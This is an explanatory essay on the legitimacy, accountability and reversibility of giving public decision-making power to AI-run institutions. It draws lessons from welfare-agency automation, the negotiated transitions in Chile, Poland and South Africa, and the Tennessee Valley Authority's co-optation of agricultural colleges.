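# Legitimacy and reversibility when public authority passes to AI-run institutions

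## Legitimacy, delegation and reversibility

Public authority is a state's power to make decisions that bind people, such as granting a benefit, assessing a tax, refusing a permit or fining a driver. Officials exercise most of it one case at a time, under rules a legislature has written. Computers began taking over parts of this work in the 1960s, and governments now give some of it to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-run institution is a public body in which AI systems take or carry out most decisions, regardless of who is formally responsible. Creating one transfers authority, which raises the questions of what would make the transfer legitimate, who would answer for the decisions, and whether the government could take the power back. Political scientists and lawyers have asked the same questions about earlier transfers, such as dictatorships handing over power and central banks becoming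 independent, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### A benefit agency in four stages

Suppose an agency decides claims for a disability benefit. A caseworker reads each claim, compares it with the statute, asks for any missing medical reports, and grants or refuses the claim. A claimant who loses can appeal to a tribunal, and a minister answers to parliament for the agency.

In the first stage, an AI system advises the caseworker. It reads the file first and flags what looks wrong or recommends an outcome. The caseworker keeps the legal authority to decide, but the system influences which claims get a hard look. Michigan uses such a system for food assistance. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that within three months it reviewed 17,500 cases before approval and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars a case. The state says that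 its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. It has not disclosed how often the system flags a sound case, so outsiders have little way to tell whether the specialists correct the system or follow it.

In the second stage the AI system issues decisions, and officials keep a veto: they either confirm a decision or reopen it when the claimant objects. The history of Dutch student grants shows how such a veto can become a formality. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a time when officials at the grants agency estimated a shopkeeper's income by eye and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s the agency brought in computers, which followed fixed rules and did not use AI. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed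 a button to accept the computer's decision. Decision-making had largely passed to the computer over some twenty years. A 1986 statute confirmed the transfer by laying down the assessment in such detail that these officials no longer handled applications, and a person looked at a claim only after a formal objection.

In the third stage the AI system decides alone, even in unusual cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. No official confirms its decisions, and claimants have no effective way to make a person reopen one. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income, came close to this with automated checks. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the automated result final. One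 check counted any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the challengers put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals that failed at 99%. Those figures come from one side of the case, and the fall in recipients does not by itself show how many people the system wrongly refused. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, as Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026).

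In the fourth stage, the AI system also revises the rules. Based on its own results, it changes what counts as income, how much evidence a claimant must send, or which claims count as risky. This gives it some lawmaking authority. Software designers already hold some of that authority, as Bovens and Zouridis pointed out, because they settle the meaning of vague terms when they turn a statute into code. The designers of the student-grant system made their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. The court could compare the software with a statute, but a reviewer has much less to compare a system with once it writes the standard it applies.

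An agency's organisation chart can look the same at every stage, so it is a poor guide to which stage the agency has reached. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, observed that engineers and data analysts work under the formal powers of ministers and senior managers, who must still approve each new application.

By late 2026, most of the AI on record in benefit agencies was in the first two stages. Nevada, like Michigan, uses it to select food-assistance cases for caseworkers to check. The Kansas labour department has automated some adjudication and leaves the cases that need judgement to its staff, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2025) gave examples from outside welfare in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, including judges who consult chatbots on the meaning of words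 and a 2023 Brazilian law that AI wrote in full. They thought complete government by AI was some way off. Albania and the United Arab Emirates have been more ambitious. Albania has an AI minister, and the Emirates plan to run half their government on AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions without a person approving each one.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a standard

The word "legitimate" has two senses, and arguments about AI in government easily slip from one to the other. The sociologist Max Weber used it for a belief. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) quotes his claim that every system of authority rests on a belief that makes people willing to obey. Polls can measure this kind of legitimacy. In the moral sense, power is legitimate when it meets the conditions that justify some people in ruling over others who are free and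 equal to them, whatever the public thinks.

People can wrongly believe that an institution is legitimate. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes about automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, assume computation is objective, and cannot inspect proprietary software. Belief in an agency's legitimacy still matters in practice, because the agency cannot work for long if the public refuses to deal with it, but such belief is weak evidence that the agency deserves its power.

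Stone and Mittelstadt also deny that accuracy, efficiency or expertise confers legitimacy. A retired judge might decide a case better than the sitting judge but would still have no right to decide it. They argue that a new relation of power needs its own justification, and give the example of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program whose maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stays in jail before trial. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for justification because it enters settings where the state already coerces people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that coercion is irrelevant if the parties, or the kind of power, have changed. For the benefit agency, the need for a new justification then depends largely on who sets the terms. A program that sorts the caseworker's files hardly changes who has power over claimants, but a vendor that decides what counts as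 income probably does, and the statute that empowered the minister may not mention vendors.

Political scientists also classify legitimacy by what makes power acceptable. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in how power over them is used, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process between the two. It is more plainly called procedural legitimacy, and it depends on officials making decisions openly, lawfully and fairly.

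Arguments for using AI in a benefit agency usually rest on output, such as quicker payment or fewer errors. Administrative law also requires legality, reasons, transparency, participation and review, so *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient. The South African government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand, which a finance ministry might count as a good result, but the High Court still found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and to social security. A legitimacy deficit is the gap between the power an institution holds and the grounds on which people can accept it. An institution that relies on output alone will have such a deficit as soon as its results turn bad, because people will have no other grounds for accepting its power.

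### Accountability

Accountability, as Bovens defined it for the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing data does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to examine it. Consultation does not meet it either, because it takes place before a decision rather than after.

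Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens included them because the possibility of a penalty separates answering to someone from merely informing them. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition would include ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but often win redress.

An AI system can log its actions and give written reasons for a decision, though those reasons may not describe how it reached the result. But it has no salary, office or reputation to lose, so *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) requires a person or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. A ministry can remove software more easily than it can dismiss a civil servant, and doing so protects the next claimant. However, the official who bought the system and the firm that sold it may face no penalty, even though they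 are the ones who could have acted otherwise.

Disclosure can also fail, even with ordinary software. Zouridis and colleagues studied two Dutch systems. One decided 77% of child-benefit cases in 2014, and the other decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people file each year. People had added to both systems over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. The minister accountable for those decisions would have struggled to tell parliament exactly what the rules were.

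### Delegation and its three problems

Delegation means giving another body or system the power to decide on one's behalf. Economists and political scientists model it as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. (This use of "agent" predates AI and includes ministers and contractors.) Voters delegate to a legislature, the legislature to a minister, and the minister to an agency. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend the chain to the AI system and examine whether the standard model's assumptions still hold.

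Most assumptions of the principal-agent model fit the delegation of public authority to an AI system. The system's outputs affect people's entitlements, and its supervisors can see its results more easily than how it produced them. The model also assumes that an agent follows its own interests. Wuttke and colleagues instead assume that an AI system departs from what the principal wants because of biased training data or a badly specified objective, without any motive. The assumption that the principal dictates the terms fits worst, because a ministry that depends on an outside vendor and has let its own specialists go cannot dictate them.

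Three problems follow, in their analysis:

- Assessability: can the principal understand how the system reaches its decisions? A supervisor in the benefit agency may see that refusals have risen and be unable to find out why.
- Dependency: can the principal still reverse the delegation? As the agency sheds caseworkers, it loses the people who could take the files back.
- Contestability: can someone challenge a decision and have it changed? A right of appeal may exist on paper while the reviewing official lacks the time to disagree with the system, or has got out of the habit.

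Good performance can make delegation harder to supervise and reverse. A system that works well attracts more cases, the agency trains fewer people to do the work without it, and the principal ends up supervising a system more competent than itself. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". In their survey experiment in Britain, people felt less in control even when they had read only about AI's benefits.

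### Taking a power back

A government can keep every legal right to end a delegation and still depend on it too heavily to end it. Legal reversibility means there is a lawful way to take a delegated power back. Parliament might repeal the statute, or the statute might contain an exit condition, a stated event or test that ends the delegation. Practical reversibility means the government has the staff, skills, records and time it needs to use the power again. An override, the power to set aside a single decision while the delegation continues, provides neither kind of reversibility, although officials who use it often will stay in practice.

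Training a new employee took eight weeks on Kansas's old labour system and takes two on the new one, PYMNTS reported. This is a real gain, but it may also mean that recent recruits have never learned to decide a routine claim unaided. If so, and the system failed, the state would have to give all of them the missing training at once.

An agency's workload may have grown in the meantime. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI helping to increase demand on public services. Some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The paper is not about reversibility, but its findings suggest that an agency that rehired all its former caseworkers could still have too few. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most such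 surges, but the quickest means, such as fees, would also keep out some people with good claims.

Budgets also adapt to the system in place. In the South African appeal, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons. Whether or not that estimate is sound, a budget based on a low number of recipients becomes a reason to keep the system that produced that number.

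A government can switch off an automated system without repairing the harm it has already done. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. Blake reported that a later state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Switching off such a system does not refund people who have already repaid money they did not owe. The error may also have spread to other agencies. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, one agency's decision became another agency's data, and staff could not delete a retracted decision, only attach a note that it was wrong.

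### What transfers between people can teach

Studies of earlier transfers of authority use the terms "negotiated transition" and "co-optation". A negotiated transition is a change of regime agreed between outgoing rulers and their opponents. The outgoing rulers usually obtain guarantees, including reserved powers, which the settlement puts beyond the control of elected government. Co-optation means bringing outsiders into an organisation to avert a threat from them. The newcomers may receive real power or only a nominal role, but they can change what the organisation does in either case.

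These older cases are useful because their outcomes are known. In each, somebody gave authority to a body they could not fully supervise, in return for peace, expertise or solvency, and later found out how much of that authority they could take back. Historians can compare what the parties promised with what they did, but nobody can yet do that for an AI-run ministry. The cases also show which safeguards mattered after relations broke down, which is hard to learn from a system that is two years old and still popular.

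The comparison is weakest on consequences. Central bankers and city managers know they can lose their posts and reputations, and this shapes how they act. Bargaining also differs, because generals and opposition leaders reached settlements that reflected the harm each could do to the other, whereas a ministry that adopts AI ordinarily bargains with a vendor. A single faulty model can also make the same mistake in every office on the same day, while a harsh caseworker harms one caseload. Finally, when power passes from one set of officials to another, a later government can still hire people who know how to govern, but after a long delegation to AI there may be few such people left.

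AI systems have some advantages over human officials. A ministry can test a system on thousands of old claims before letting it decide new ones, but has no comparable way to try out a governor or a general. It can also keep the earlier version of a system and go back to it if the replacement does worse.

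## Negotiated transitions in Chile, Poland and South Africa

Around 1990, authoritarian governments in Chile, Poland and South Africa gave up power under settlements that protected them afterwards. Rulers who hand over a government lose control of the police, the courts and the budget, and their successors may want to imprison them. Their opponents may want them gone but lack the force to remove them. The settlements' protections lasted about two years in Poland and five in South Africa, and some of those in Chile lasted more than thirty.

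### Why the two sides bargain

In political science, a "pact" is an agreement in which outgoing rulers and opposition leaders promise to respect each other's vital interests. The idea owes most to Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who argued in 1986 that an authoritarian regime is a coalition whose members want different things. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, they described "soft-liners", who hold important posts but realise that the regime will eventually need elections to justify itself, and think it cannot wait too long before granting some freedoms. This gives them something to discuss with moderate opponents. Schmitter recalled in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that he and O'Donnell had virtually no earlier literature to use and relied on case studies by other members of their project, so their account is a set of informed generalisations rather than a tested theory.

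In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Adam Przeworski tried to explain the timing by what each member of the ruling group expects the others to do. A minister who is alone in calling for reform takes a large risk, but once reform looks likely, a minister who stays out of it is in danger. Foreign pressure can change these expectations. A loss of legitimacy can too, but only if it clearly signals that something has to be done, and private disillusionment is not enough. The regime starts to break down when some of its members look for support outside it. Przeworski thought no compromise could emerge while the ruling group stayed united, which is why most of the dictatorships he knew of had fallen only in war.

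*Gaming Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) argues that rich supporters of a dictatorship may prefer democracy if they can build in obstacles to redistribution beforehand. It points out that dictators sometimes seize the property of the wealthy, who have no reliable courts to protect them.

But a promise made before a handover is hard to enforce after it. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) reported two versions of this objection in *Dealing with Dictators*. Barbara Geddes concluded that pacts explained little about most transitions because nobody could enforce them once democracy had arrived. James Fearon argued that a minority expecting to lose power does better to fight now than to accept a constitution that cannot credibly protect it later. An outgoing ruler who takes the objection seriously will want some power that his successors cannot take away.

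### Reserved powers

In *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, Valenzuela (1990) distinguished two forms of reserved power. A tutelary power is a broad, ill-defined authority to oversee an elected government. A reserved domain is a specific area of policy that elected officials want to control but cannot.

Chile's armed forces had both tutelary powers and reserved domains. Their tutelary powers came from the constitution, which made them guarantors of the "institutional order" without explaining what that meant, and from a National Security Council that could examine anything it thought a grave threat to that order. Military and police commanders held four of the council's eight seats. The reserved domains included military funding. The armed forces received income directly from copper sales, and their budget could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms. Elected officials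 also had almost no say over promotions, arms purchases or what the military academies taught. A special law barred Congress from investigating misconduct by earlier officials, and an amnesty protected soldiers from prosecution for human rights abuses.

Established democracies also keep some decisions away from elected politicians, and Valenzuela gave the US Federal Reserve as an example. He thought such arrangements differed in origin from the reserved domains of new democracies. Leaders who answer to voters may agree to insulate a policy, whereas a reserved domain depends on an open or veiled threat to bring back the old regime and, he thought, could not last in the long run without one.

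### Chile's 1980 constitution and the vote of 1988

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a 1973 coup. A commission of lawyers spent years drafting a new constitution, which the junta then revised in secret. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) describes the plebiscite that followed in September 1980. The military ran it under a state of emergency and heavy censorship, and no organised opposition could campaign. Officially, 67% voted in favour. The vote gave the constitution very little input legitimacy, although the regime cited the result for years.

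The constitution also scheduled a vote for 1988, in which Chileans would accept or reject a single presidential candidate chosen by the junta. The junta chose Pinochet, and to his surprise 55% voted against him. He accepted the result. The opposition parties, united as the Concertación, won the election of December 1989, and their candidate Patricio Aylwin became president in March 1990.

Between the defeat and the election, the regime amended the constitution, and voters approved the package in July 1989. Most accounts treat it as a compromise, because experts and party leaders from both sides worked on it. Albertus and Menaldo think the regime controlled the terms and the pace. The contents give some support to each reading:

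- The opposition gained an easier amendment procedure, because two successive congresses no longer had to approve a change. The number of elected senators rose from 26 to 38, which cut the share held by nine appointed senators from 26% to 19%.
- The military gained its budget floor and a rule that stopped the president from forcing senior officers to retire. The law governing the armed forces also became an "organic" law, a category that Congress could change only with a special majority.
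- The first elected president's term fell from eight years to four. The regime expected to lose that election.

The special majorities mattered. The 1989 package lowered the threshold for organic laws from three-fifths of each chamber to four-sevenths, but amending the constitution still took three-fifths, or two-thirds for the most protected chapters. The drafters had chosen such numbers carefully. Minutes reproduced by Diario Constitucional (2022) record the lawyer Jaime Guzmán asking whether three-fifths could apply to both organic laws and amendments, because people would find two-thirds hard to accept.

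### How the two-seat rule worked

Every electoral district in Chile had two seats. Parties formed alliances, each alliance put up a list of at most two candidates, and each voter chose one candidate. The list with the most votes took the first seat. It won the second seat only if it had at least twice as many votes as the list in second place.

Suppose one list wins 60% of the vote and another wins 35%, with the rest going to small parties. The leading list would need 70%, twice the second list's share, to take both seats, so each list gets one despite the 25-point gap. In a contest between only two lists, each gets one seat whenever the weaker list's share, *s*, is more than a third, because the leader's share, 1 − *s*, is then less than 2*s*.

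This suited the Chilean right very well. The regime completed the rule after the 1988 plebiscite had shown how support was distributed, and the right could expect between a third and a half of the vote in most districts. Albertus and Menaldo explain that the usual systems looked dangerous to the right because a winner-takes-all rule might have wiped it out, and ordinary proportional representation might have left it with too few seats to block constitutional change.

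In 1989 the right's main alliance won 33% of the vote for the lower house and 40% of the seats, according to Valenzuela. It also won 33% of the Senate vote and took 16 of the 38 elected seats, or 42%. The nine appointed senators, whom Pinochet and bodies close to the regime had chosen, brought its side to 25 of 47 seats, so an alliance with a third of the vote could block any law. Small parties outside the two big alliances did far worse. In 1997 the Communists won 6.9% of the vote for the lower house and no seats.

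The electoral rule kept the special majorities out of reach, and changing that rule itself took a special majority. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan wrote of an "interlocking set" of such constraints in *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, and the term was close to literal in Chile. The lower house had 120 seats in 60 districts, so an alliance that came first everywhere was sure of only 60. Changing an organic law took 69 votes, which meant beating the rival list by two to one in nine districts. Changing a protected chapter of the constitution took 80 votes, which meant doing so in twenty. It was harder still in the Senate, where the 22 elected senators outside the right's alliance were five votes short of the majority for an organic law and ten short of the majority for a protected chapter.

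### How Chile removed the guarantees

The constitution guaranteed Pinochet command of the army for eight years after the handover. Aylwin asked him to resign and he refused, but he gave up the post in 1998, when the eight years ended. The main guarantees without an end date lasted longer.

| Guarantee | What replaced it | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed senators, and lifetime seats for former presidents | A fully elected Senate | 2005 |
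| Service chiefs whom the president could not dismiss | Dismissal by the president after informing Congress | 2005 |
| Two-seat electoral rule | Proportional representation | 2015 |
| Majorities of three-fifths and two-thirds to amend the constitution | Four-sevenths | 2022 |
| Four-sevenths majority for organic laws | An absolute majority of members | After the 2022 change |

The Concertación tried and failed to remove several of these guarantees in the 1990s. It succeeded in 2005 partly because Pinochet had become a liability. British police had arrested him in London in 1998 at Spain's request, a Chilean court later stripped him of immunity, and his old allies began to distance themselves from him. A recession in 1998 and 1999 had also unsettled politics.

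But the right had a more practical reason to agree. Centre-left presidents had by then begun to fill appointed Senate seats, and the right could see that those seats would soon work against it. In exchange for giving them up, it asked for a weaker presidency and a constitutional court better able to block changes to the electoral rule. Albertus and Menaldo conclude that the right was protecting its long-term position. Others credit a new generation of politicians and a more assertive opposition, but that does not easily explain why the electoral rule survived another ten years.

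Law 20.840, published on 5 May 2015, ended the electoral rule almost exactly 26 years after the regime imposed it (Zapata, 2015). Every earlier Concertación government that tried to replace it had lacked the votes. The new system admitted more parties, and *Los Efectos de la Reforma Electoral de 2015* (2025) found a sustained rise in party fragmentation, which could make the country harder to govern.

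Chile lowered the special majorities for constitutional amendments during an attempt to replace the whole constitution. Congress had amended the old text to allow an elected body to write a new one, and that body finished its draft in July 2022. Some senators doubted that voters would accept it. Their motion, which Diario Constitucional (2022) published, proposed a uniform four-sevenths majority for amendments, so that if voters rejected the draft, the country would not be left with rules it could hardly change. The official gazette printed the resulting law on 23 August 2022 as *Modifica quórums de reforma de la Constitución Política de la República*. Four-sevenths of today's larger Congress is 89 of 155 deputies and 29 of 50 senators, according to the lower house's guide, *Tipos de leyes y sus quórum*.

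The change also led to a lower threshold for organic laws, an absolute majority, because it made little sense for them to be as hard to change as the constitution. Libertad y Desarrollo, a think tank founded by two senior figures of the Pinochet regime, warned in *Materias contempladas en la Propuesta Constitucional* (2023) that many institutions had lost their protection as a result.

Voters rejected the 2022 draft. Congress then set up a more controlled process, with a commission to prepare a first text, an elected council of 50 members and a committee of lawyers to check what was admissible. El Maule Informa reported that the lawyers needed approval from four-sevenths of each chamber. Voters rejected the second draft too, in 2023, and the 1980 constitution stayed in force with its many amendments. Because voters were turning down two particular replacements, after elected governments had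 removed most of what made the original objectionable, the results are poor evidence that Chileans approve of Pinochet's settlement.

### Poland and South Africa

The Polish government and the Solidarity movement negotiated at the Round Table in early 1989. They agreed that in the coming election the communist party and its allies would keep most of the seats in the lower house, while candidates would compete freely for the rest and for a new senate. This gave the communists a majority only as long as their allies stayed with them, and they had no means of holding the coalition together. Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest, and the small parties that had always voted with the communists changed sides. Within months Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity, although the rule on reserved seats had not changed. A fully free election ended the reserved seats about two years after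 the agreement.

Scholars of transitions often assume that the founding bargain sets a country's course for a long time. Munck and Leff examined this thesis across South America and Eastern Europe in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*. Chile fits it well. Poland's case is a reason not to predict a country's future from the text of its bargain, because the 1989 agreement was out of date by the end of that summer.

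In South Africa the National Party, which had governed under apartheid, agreed to share power with the African National Congress (ANC) for the first five years after the 1994 election. Under the terms Albertus and Menaldo list, the National Party kept a place in a cabinet that was supposed to decide by consensus, white minorities in some local governments could veto policies that affected them, and a "sunset clause" protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from replacement. The National Party withdrew from the government before the five years ended.

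South Africa's negotiators wrote an interim constitution with a list of principles that the permanent one had to respect. An elected assembly then drafted the permanent text, and the new Constitutional Court had to certify that it complied. The court sent the first version back and certified a revised one. This process gave the National Party some protection against a majority that ignored the bargain, but judges applied the test, and the party could not block the result.

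Albertus and Menaldo are more pessimistic. They think the National Party had something close to a veto over the design of the new state, and they connect this with later inequality. Black South Africans make up about 80% of the population but earn on average a sixth of what white South Africans earn. The Daily Maverick applied their argument to farmland, most of which still belongs to white owners, and laid much of the blame on a constitution that the old elite helped to write. The power-sharing cabinet cannot explain these inequalities, since it ended decades ago. Protection for property might be part of the explanation, but so might the conduct of the ANC's own leaders, whom Albertus and Menaldo accuse of guarding their new wealth.

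Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, worried more generally that a power-sharing pact, even one that begins democratically, can do harm if it lasts too long, because it can keep new groups out of politics. South Africa's pact expired before that could happen.

### Inherited constitutions since 1800

Albertus and Menaldo counted 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), as in Chile, the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had written and adopted. After 1950 the share was 70%. Twenty-six of the 80 democracies later replaced the constitution they had inherited. In 2006, 22 of the inherited constitutions were still in force without amendment.

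The two authors then estimated that the rate at which these constitutions were amended or replaced was 156% higher once the former dictator had died. An economic crisis made change much more likely after the dictator's death but had no detectable effect before it. They infer that the old guard finds it harder to organise to defend the constitution after losing its central figure. Chile doesn't fit this pattern neatly because Pinochet was still alive in 2005, so they have to argue that disgrace had much the same effect as death.

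They also found that democracies with unamended inherited constitutions were less equal on several measures. For example, the proportion of adults who could vote was about seven percentage points lower than in democracies with constitutions of their own. Valenzuela observed in 1990 that modern transitions lead to votes for all adults, so this difference must come largely from older transitions and is weak evidence about recent ones.

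They answer Geddes and Fearon with evidence about what happened to the dictators. Among 102 rulers who were the last in office before democracy, those whose constitutions survived the transition were 25% less likely to suffer exile, prison or death. This difference would be hard to explain if guarantees were worthless after a handover.

A ruling group strong enough to impose a constitution probably also has money, friendly newspapers and loyal officers, and these could protect its leaders even without the constitution. The study controls for the type of dictatorship, national income, civil war and the ruler's time in office, but these are only rough guides to how strong a ruling group was just before it left.

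The measure is also coarse. Poland in 1989 and Chile in 1990 count as having inherited a constitution, although Poland had replaced its inherited constitution by 1992. Portugal counts as having written its own, even though that constitution let a council of officers review laws. Albertus and Menaldo argue that borderline decisions like the one on Portugal work against their thesis, because they hide some of the old regime's influence. South Africa, the example that opens their book, is missing from the list of transitions, presumably because their definition of democracy requires the governing party to lose an election at some point, and the ANC had not.

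### Why some guarantees outlasted others

Guarantees ended most reliably when they had an end date. South Africa's power-sharing would have lapsed without a vote or the National Party's agreement. The same was true of Pinochet's command of the army. Chile's appointed senators served eight-year terms, but their seats had no end date, so new appointees would always replace them.

When a guarantee had no end date, its survival depended heavily on whether its beneficiaries could vote on removing it. In Chile, the right could block most constitutional amendments with just over two-fifths of the seats in either chamber, and until 2005 the electoral rule and the appointed senators together gave it more than that in the Senate. Each guarantee therefore ended when its beneficiaries no longer needed it or became too weak to fill their share of the seats. Poland's communists had a nominal majority,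 which should have been a stronger defence, but some of its seats belonged to other parties.

The Chilean record also qualifies Valenzuela's view that such powers depend on the threat of a coup. That view was reasonable in 1990, when Pinochet still commanded the army. But the electoral rule lasted until 2015, by which time a coup was a remote prospect. The threat may have been necessary to establish the guarantees, but a shortage of votes to repeal them was enough to keep them in place.

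### The case for guarantees

Defenders of these settlements say that they secured a peaceful transfer of power, and that the alternative was more years of dictatorship or a war. Przeworski similarly argues that regimes tend to end in violence if compromise is impossible. The finding that protected dictators suffer less punishment suggests that guarantees give rulers a real benefit in return for leaving. Valenzuela accepted that reserved powers could ease the first step, installing an elected government, but objected that they then obstruct the second, in which that government gains full authority.

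Wider comparisons support bargaining more clearly than they support reserved powers. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) argues that liberal democracy is most likely to improve when several political forces agree on a constitution, especially in the early years. Several forces agreed on South Africa's final text, whereas one side wrote Chile's 1980 constitution in secret. Graham, Miller and Strøm found that inclusive power-sharing, such as ethnic quotas, helped democracies to survive only in countries emerging from conflict. That finding would favour South Africa's arrangement but offers little support for Chile's appointed senators. Research on pacts has concentrated on successful ones, so it probably makes pacts look more reliable than they are.

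The defence is harder to apply to Chile because Pinochet's government wrote most of the guarantees in 1980, when he expected to stay in office. The opposition therefore cannot have granted them in exchange for his departure. They may still have made defeat easier for him to accept in 1988, because he knew that he would keep command of the army and that his allies would keep a veto. The regime settled the electoral rule after he had lost. It did not need to offer an end date for that rule, so nobody found out whether he would have left if the rule had been temporary.

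## The Tennessee Valley Authority and how co-optation works

The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a federal agency to develop the Tennessee River basin, which covers parts of seven southern states. The TVA built dams to control floods and generate electricity, and it made fertiliser. Its leaders said they governed through the people of the valley. The sociologist Philip Selznick examined that claim in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) and concluded that the agency had given real power over its policies to a group of agricultural colleges and their allies.

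No statute gave the colleges this power, so a farmer who disliked their influence over the TVA would have had trouble proving that it existed. Pinochet's guarantees in Chile were in a published constitution, so his opponents could at least work out how many votes they needed to repeal them.

### An expert agency in need of friends

Three directors ran the TVA. Arthur Morgan was a flood-control engineer, and David Lilienthal was a lawyer who had fought the private power companies in Wisconsin. Harcourt Morgan, no relation to Arthur, was president of the University of Tennessee and very popular in the valley. According to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, he spoke for farm owners.

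The agency could make most of its decisions in the region without referring them to Washington, but it had powerful enemies. Power companies fought it in court until 1939, and many southern politicians distrusted federal officials who answered to nobody in their states. Lilienthal replied with the "grass roots" doctrine, which held that a federal agency should work with and through state and local bodies. Selznick thought the doctrine was partly sincere and partly a defence against the charge that the TVA was a remote bureaucracy.

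In 1933 the TVA needed a way to reach farmers, whose eroding hillsides were washing soil into the rivers it wanted to control. It chose to use the land-grant colleges, state institutions that taught agriculture with federal support, rather than set up its own local organisations. The colleges ran extension services, which placed an adviser called a county agent in most rural counties.

### From threat to policy

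Selznick worked at the agency's offices in 1942 and 1943, reading files and interviewing staff. He found that co-optation in the farm programme happened in three steps.

The TVA first faced a threat from the colleges, which regarded farm advice as their own territory and had a strong ally in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that had grown up around the county agents. Setting up a rival federal service would have made enemies of both. Working with them would give the TVA a ready-made field staff and the support of some conservatives in Congress.

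The agency then brought the colleges into its agricultural work. Harcourt Morgan took charge of agriculture, and the TVA signed an agreement with the Department of Agriculture and the colleges of the seven states. County agents helped choose "test-demonstration" farms, where farmers received the agency's phosphate fertiliser and showed their neighbours how to use it. The TVA paid the colleges for much of this work and staffed its own agricultural department largely with people from the colleges, who continued to see the colleges' interests as their own.

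Finally, the newcomers affected decisions that had little to do with fertiliser. Selznick, who called them "the agriculturists", found that they opposed the agency's foresters and recreation planners as well as other federal departments. Their position on the board helped them. Lilienthal and Arthur Morgan were bitterly at odds until President Roosevelt dismissed Arthur Morgan in 1938, so Lilienthal needed Harcourt Morgan's vote on the three-member board. Harcourt Morgan supported him on electricity, which gave Lilienthal good reason to leave agriculture to him.

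### Formal and informal co-optation

Selznick distinguishes formal from informal co-optation by what the organisation gives away. In formal co-optation, it openly appoints outsiders to committees or posts, usually because it needs public consent or help with its work. The outsiders share the appearance of power and the responsibility for results, but the organisation still makes the decisions. In informal co-optation, it lets a group that could harm it share in making decisions.

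Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018) explain in *Dusty Books?* that informal co-optation has to stay out of sight because yielding to a powerful interest is somewhat illegitimate for a body that is supposed to serve everybody. They quote Selznick's description of formal co-optation as sharing the "public symbols or administrative burdens of authority" without transferring power.

The TVA co-opted the valley's farmers formally, through farmers' associations that grew out of its test-demonstration programme. By mid-1949 these associations served all but 10 of the 125 valley counties. They mainly bought and handled fertiliser. Some may have done this useful work well, but Selznick found that the county agent usually dominated such groups. The associations did not decide what the TVA would make or which farmers it would try to reach, whereas the colleges, whose influence was informal, could affect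 both decisions.

The two kinds can support each other. The associations let the agency point to thousands of participating farmers, which made the grass-roots doctrine believable and drew attention away from the colleges. (Political scientists also use "co-optation" for autocrats who give rivals posts to keep them quiet.)

### What changed, and for whom

The farm programme concentrated on fertiliser. Phosphate helps grass and clover grow, so the TVA hoped farmers would move row crops off the slopes and put the land under pasture. This was sound agronomy, but planners had expected soil work to be planned by watershed and coordinated with the dams, while the colleges worked farm by farm. Other kinds of land treatment received less attention.

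Selznick thought the agriculturists also reversed the TVA's policy on buying land around its reservoirs. At first the agency bought a wide strip beyond the waterline, to protect the shore and keep it open to the public. The agriculturists objected to public ownership of farmland, and the agency began buying little more than it needed for the reservoirs themselves. Private owners therefore kept shoreline that public dams had made more valuable.

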